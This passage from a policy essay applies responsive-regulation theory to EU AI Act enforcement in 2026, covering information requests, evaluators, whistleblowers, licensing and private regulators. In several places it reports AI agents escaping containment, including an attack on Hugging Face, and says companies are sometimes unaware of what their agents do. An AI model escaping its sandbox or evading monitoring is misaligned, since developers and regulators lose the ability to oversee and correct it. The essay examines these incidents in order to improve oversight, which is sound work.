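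The threat of a fine is more credible, because the Google penalty showed that the Commission would fine an American company despite the reaction. By mid-September Google had changed its search results to stop favoring its own services, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). However, this is one case under another law, and Google may already have been planning the change.

Civil society groups want the Commission to use its powers early. In an appeal quoted by Soares, they argued that the credibility of the whole system depends on using penalties in appropriate circumstances. An open letter summarized by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, calls for the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to market removal and fines. Responsive regulation supports this only in part. A developer has to believe that the Commission will escalate, but the Commission should stop escalating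 if the developer answers honestly and fixes the problem. An evaluation would be a sensible next step either way, since it would show whether the problem is fixed.

#### Slow letters and fast models

OpenAI released Astra within two weeks of the Commission's first requests. On November 9, the AI Office was still analyzing the answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A regulator that takes three months to complete a round of questions may reach its conclusion after the developer has replaced the model.

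In terms of Scholz's game, the Commission could shorten each round by asking for the same few facts every month, such as the number of containment failures and how long each lasted. With routine reports, it also would not have to decide whether each incident was serious enough to justify a formal letter.

*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) is one of the few works to apply this family of theories to AI by name. It recommends that efforts to improve AI governance start from Black and Baldwin's five tasks for a regulator: detecting violations, developing a response, enforcing it, assessing the result and changing the approach. It leaves the detailed analysis to others. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) has a heading called "Enforcement Pyramid" for the AI Act, and lists advance checks, fines and supervised test environments under it. The list doesn't apply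 the theory, because nothing in it depends on how a company behaves.

#### Information that only the developer has

Detection is the hardest of Black and Baldwin's tasks here. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Portuguese journalists that the Commission had received incident reports but still lacked complete information. It had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO, she also said that the companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing.

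Responsive regulation has no good answer when a developer doesn't know that its AI agent has escaped. A friendly inspector can get a nursing home manager to admit what he knows, and a threat can make him admit more, but neither can get him to reveal what he doesn't know. The regulator would do better to require developers to monitor their agents and keep the logs. It could then be lenient with a company that finds and reports an escape, and strict with one that failed to monitor.

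The open letter criticizes the Act for basing its most demanding duties on what developers declare about themselves, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use, test results and similar matters. In May 2026, the Commission's powers had not yet taken effect, and it could not demand access to a model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, but that Anthropic had made no such offer after four or five meetings about Mythos.

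The Commission can now require access to a model for an evaluation and is building secure test environments. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that it has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, supported by a panel of 60 independent experts. Part-time advisers can suggest good questions, but the Commission still needs people who can spend weeks testing a model.

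#### No time for a warning

If a model could help someone cause mass deaths, the regulator cannot send a warning letter and wait to see whether the developer ignores it. The AI Act partly allows for faster action. The Commission may order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It may also request that a developer withdraw a model where "necessary and appropriate", and the text does not require such an evaluation first. On this reading, the Commission could go straight to the most severe measure in an emergency, though it would have to defend the decision afterwards.

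Withdrawing a model would come too late if it causes harm before release, and would help little if anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because copies remain. In these cases a regulator needs the power to stop work early and temporarily, as a veterinarian can halt a procedure before the committee meets. None of the laws described above clearly provides this power.

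### Evaluators, auditors and employees

Tripartism, which adds a third-party watchdog, would suit the AI industry because outsiders know so little about it. Europe has part of such a system in place. The Brussels Times reports that the European Commission has opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build products on another company's model. Those companies may be the most useful informants because they have technical staff and notice when a model changes.

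The scientific panel comes closer to what Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind. The AI Office briefs the panel's members on enforcement, they can raise an alert about a systemic risk, and they supplied some of the questions about the summer's incidents. But the panel advises the Commission and is not an independent party to the case. If the Commission drops a case for political reasons, the Act gives neither the panel nor a complainant a right to prosecute in its place.

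Employees see the most, and an engineer who has watched an agent escape knows it happened without an evaluation. However, SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves these risks, so a product engineer who discovers a problem may have to rely on general whistleblower laws.

The AI Act also makes developers of very capable models have outside experts test them, Virkkunen told the journalists. If the developer chooses and pays the experts, the experts have a reason to please it, as did the auditors whom factories paid. A regulator could choose the evaluator from an approved list and bill the developer. The regulator should also receive the full report at the same time as the developer, before anyone negotiates over the wording.

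In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match this. An embedded evaluator could see how a model behaves during training and hear what worries the staff, unlike one who only receives the finished model two weeks before launch.

An embedded evaluator may also come to see things as the company does. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long each of its resident inspectors stays at an American nuclear plant. It also pays the inspectors and can act on what they find. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised would depend on the companies' continued consent. Unless they are allowed to report directly to a regulator, they will have much the same problem as a safety team, with less authority inside the company.

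### Principles, licences and private regulators

Regulators also disagree about what to enforce. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as a duty to develop frontier AI safely. Regulators and third parties would closely monitor how developers comply, while governments urgently build up their expertise. The requirements would probably become more specific as everyone learned what works.

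They rest this advice on seven assumptions:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still immature.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can assess a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
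- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

They concede that more detailed rules might be better if some of these assumptions are wrong. The events of 2026 fit the first five fairly well. OpenAI's controls on single actions missed harmful sequences of actions, and a government rule written a year earlier would probably have specified the same kind of controls. The sixth assumption looks weaker, because a regulator that learns about escapes from newspapers is not yet well placed to assess anyone's practices.

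Braithwaite's nursing home research gives some support to broad standards, but the Australian inspectors who applied them walked through the homes and talked to residents. A regulator that sees only documents would have to accept an AI developer's own interpretation of a broad standard. Principles therefore depend on the close oversight that Schuett and colleagues ask for, and a government that adopts the principles but postpones the oversight will achieve very little.

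Some requirements can be specific from the start. A deadline for reporting an escaped agent and a duty to keep logs, for example, will not go out of date when the next model appears.

#### Permission before release

Other proposals would require developers to get permission first. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME$^{2}$D Model* (2025) summarizes an influential framework by Anderljung and others that combines voluntary self-regulation and certification, a regulator with power to detect and punish violations, and licences to develop or deploy frontier models. This combination resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid of strategies for a whole industry, with licensing as the most demanding level.

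Under the AI Act, a developer can keep selling a model while the Commission reads its answers, so it can benefit from delay. If it needed a licence to sell the model, it would have a reason to answer quickly and completely, like the production manager who needs a qualified person's signature. The regulator could also refuse a licence without accusing anyone of a violation, so a refusal need not cause the resentment that a punishment would.

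Licensing would demand much more of the regulator, though. According to TVN24, Virkkunen has said that evaluating the most advanced models is getting harder and takes expertise and time. An understaffed office would either delay useful models or approve whatever the developer sends. The licence would also have to cover the right activity. A licence to deploy would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, but a licence to train or test might have required a stronger sandbox. The regulator could require such licences only for the few models near a dangerous threshold, so that it would not have to approve every minor update.

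#### Private governance

People who doubt that governments can keep up with AI have proposed giving the work of regulation to private bodies. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find better methods. The regulators could pay more than a government agency and hire people who understand the technology.

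A developer choosing its own regulator might prefer a lenient one, so the government would have to check the regulators' results and revoke the licences of those that let their clients misbehave. That is easier than evaluating every model, but it still requires enough expertise to recognize a bad evaluation. With only about ten large customers, a private regulator could also lose a big part of its income by offending one of them.

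Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which developers certified by a government-authorized private body would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. That protection would give developers a reason to join and the private body a useful sanction, since a developer that lost its certificate would also lose the protection.

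Krawiec's criticism of corporate compliance programs applies here, because a developer that wants the protection has a reason to get its certificate as cheaply as possible. Ball's certifiers would need frequent access to the models themselves, and the government would have to be willing to withdraw authorization from a certifier that missed too many problems.
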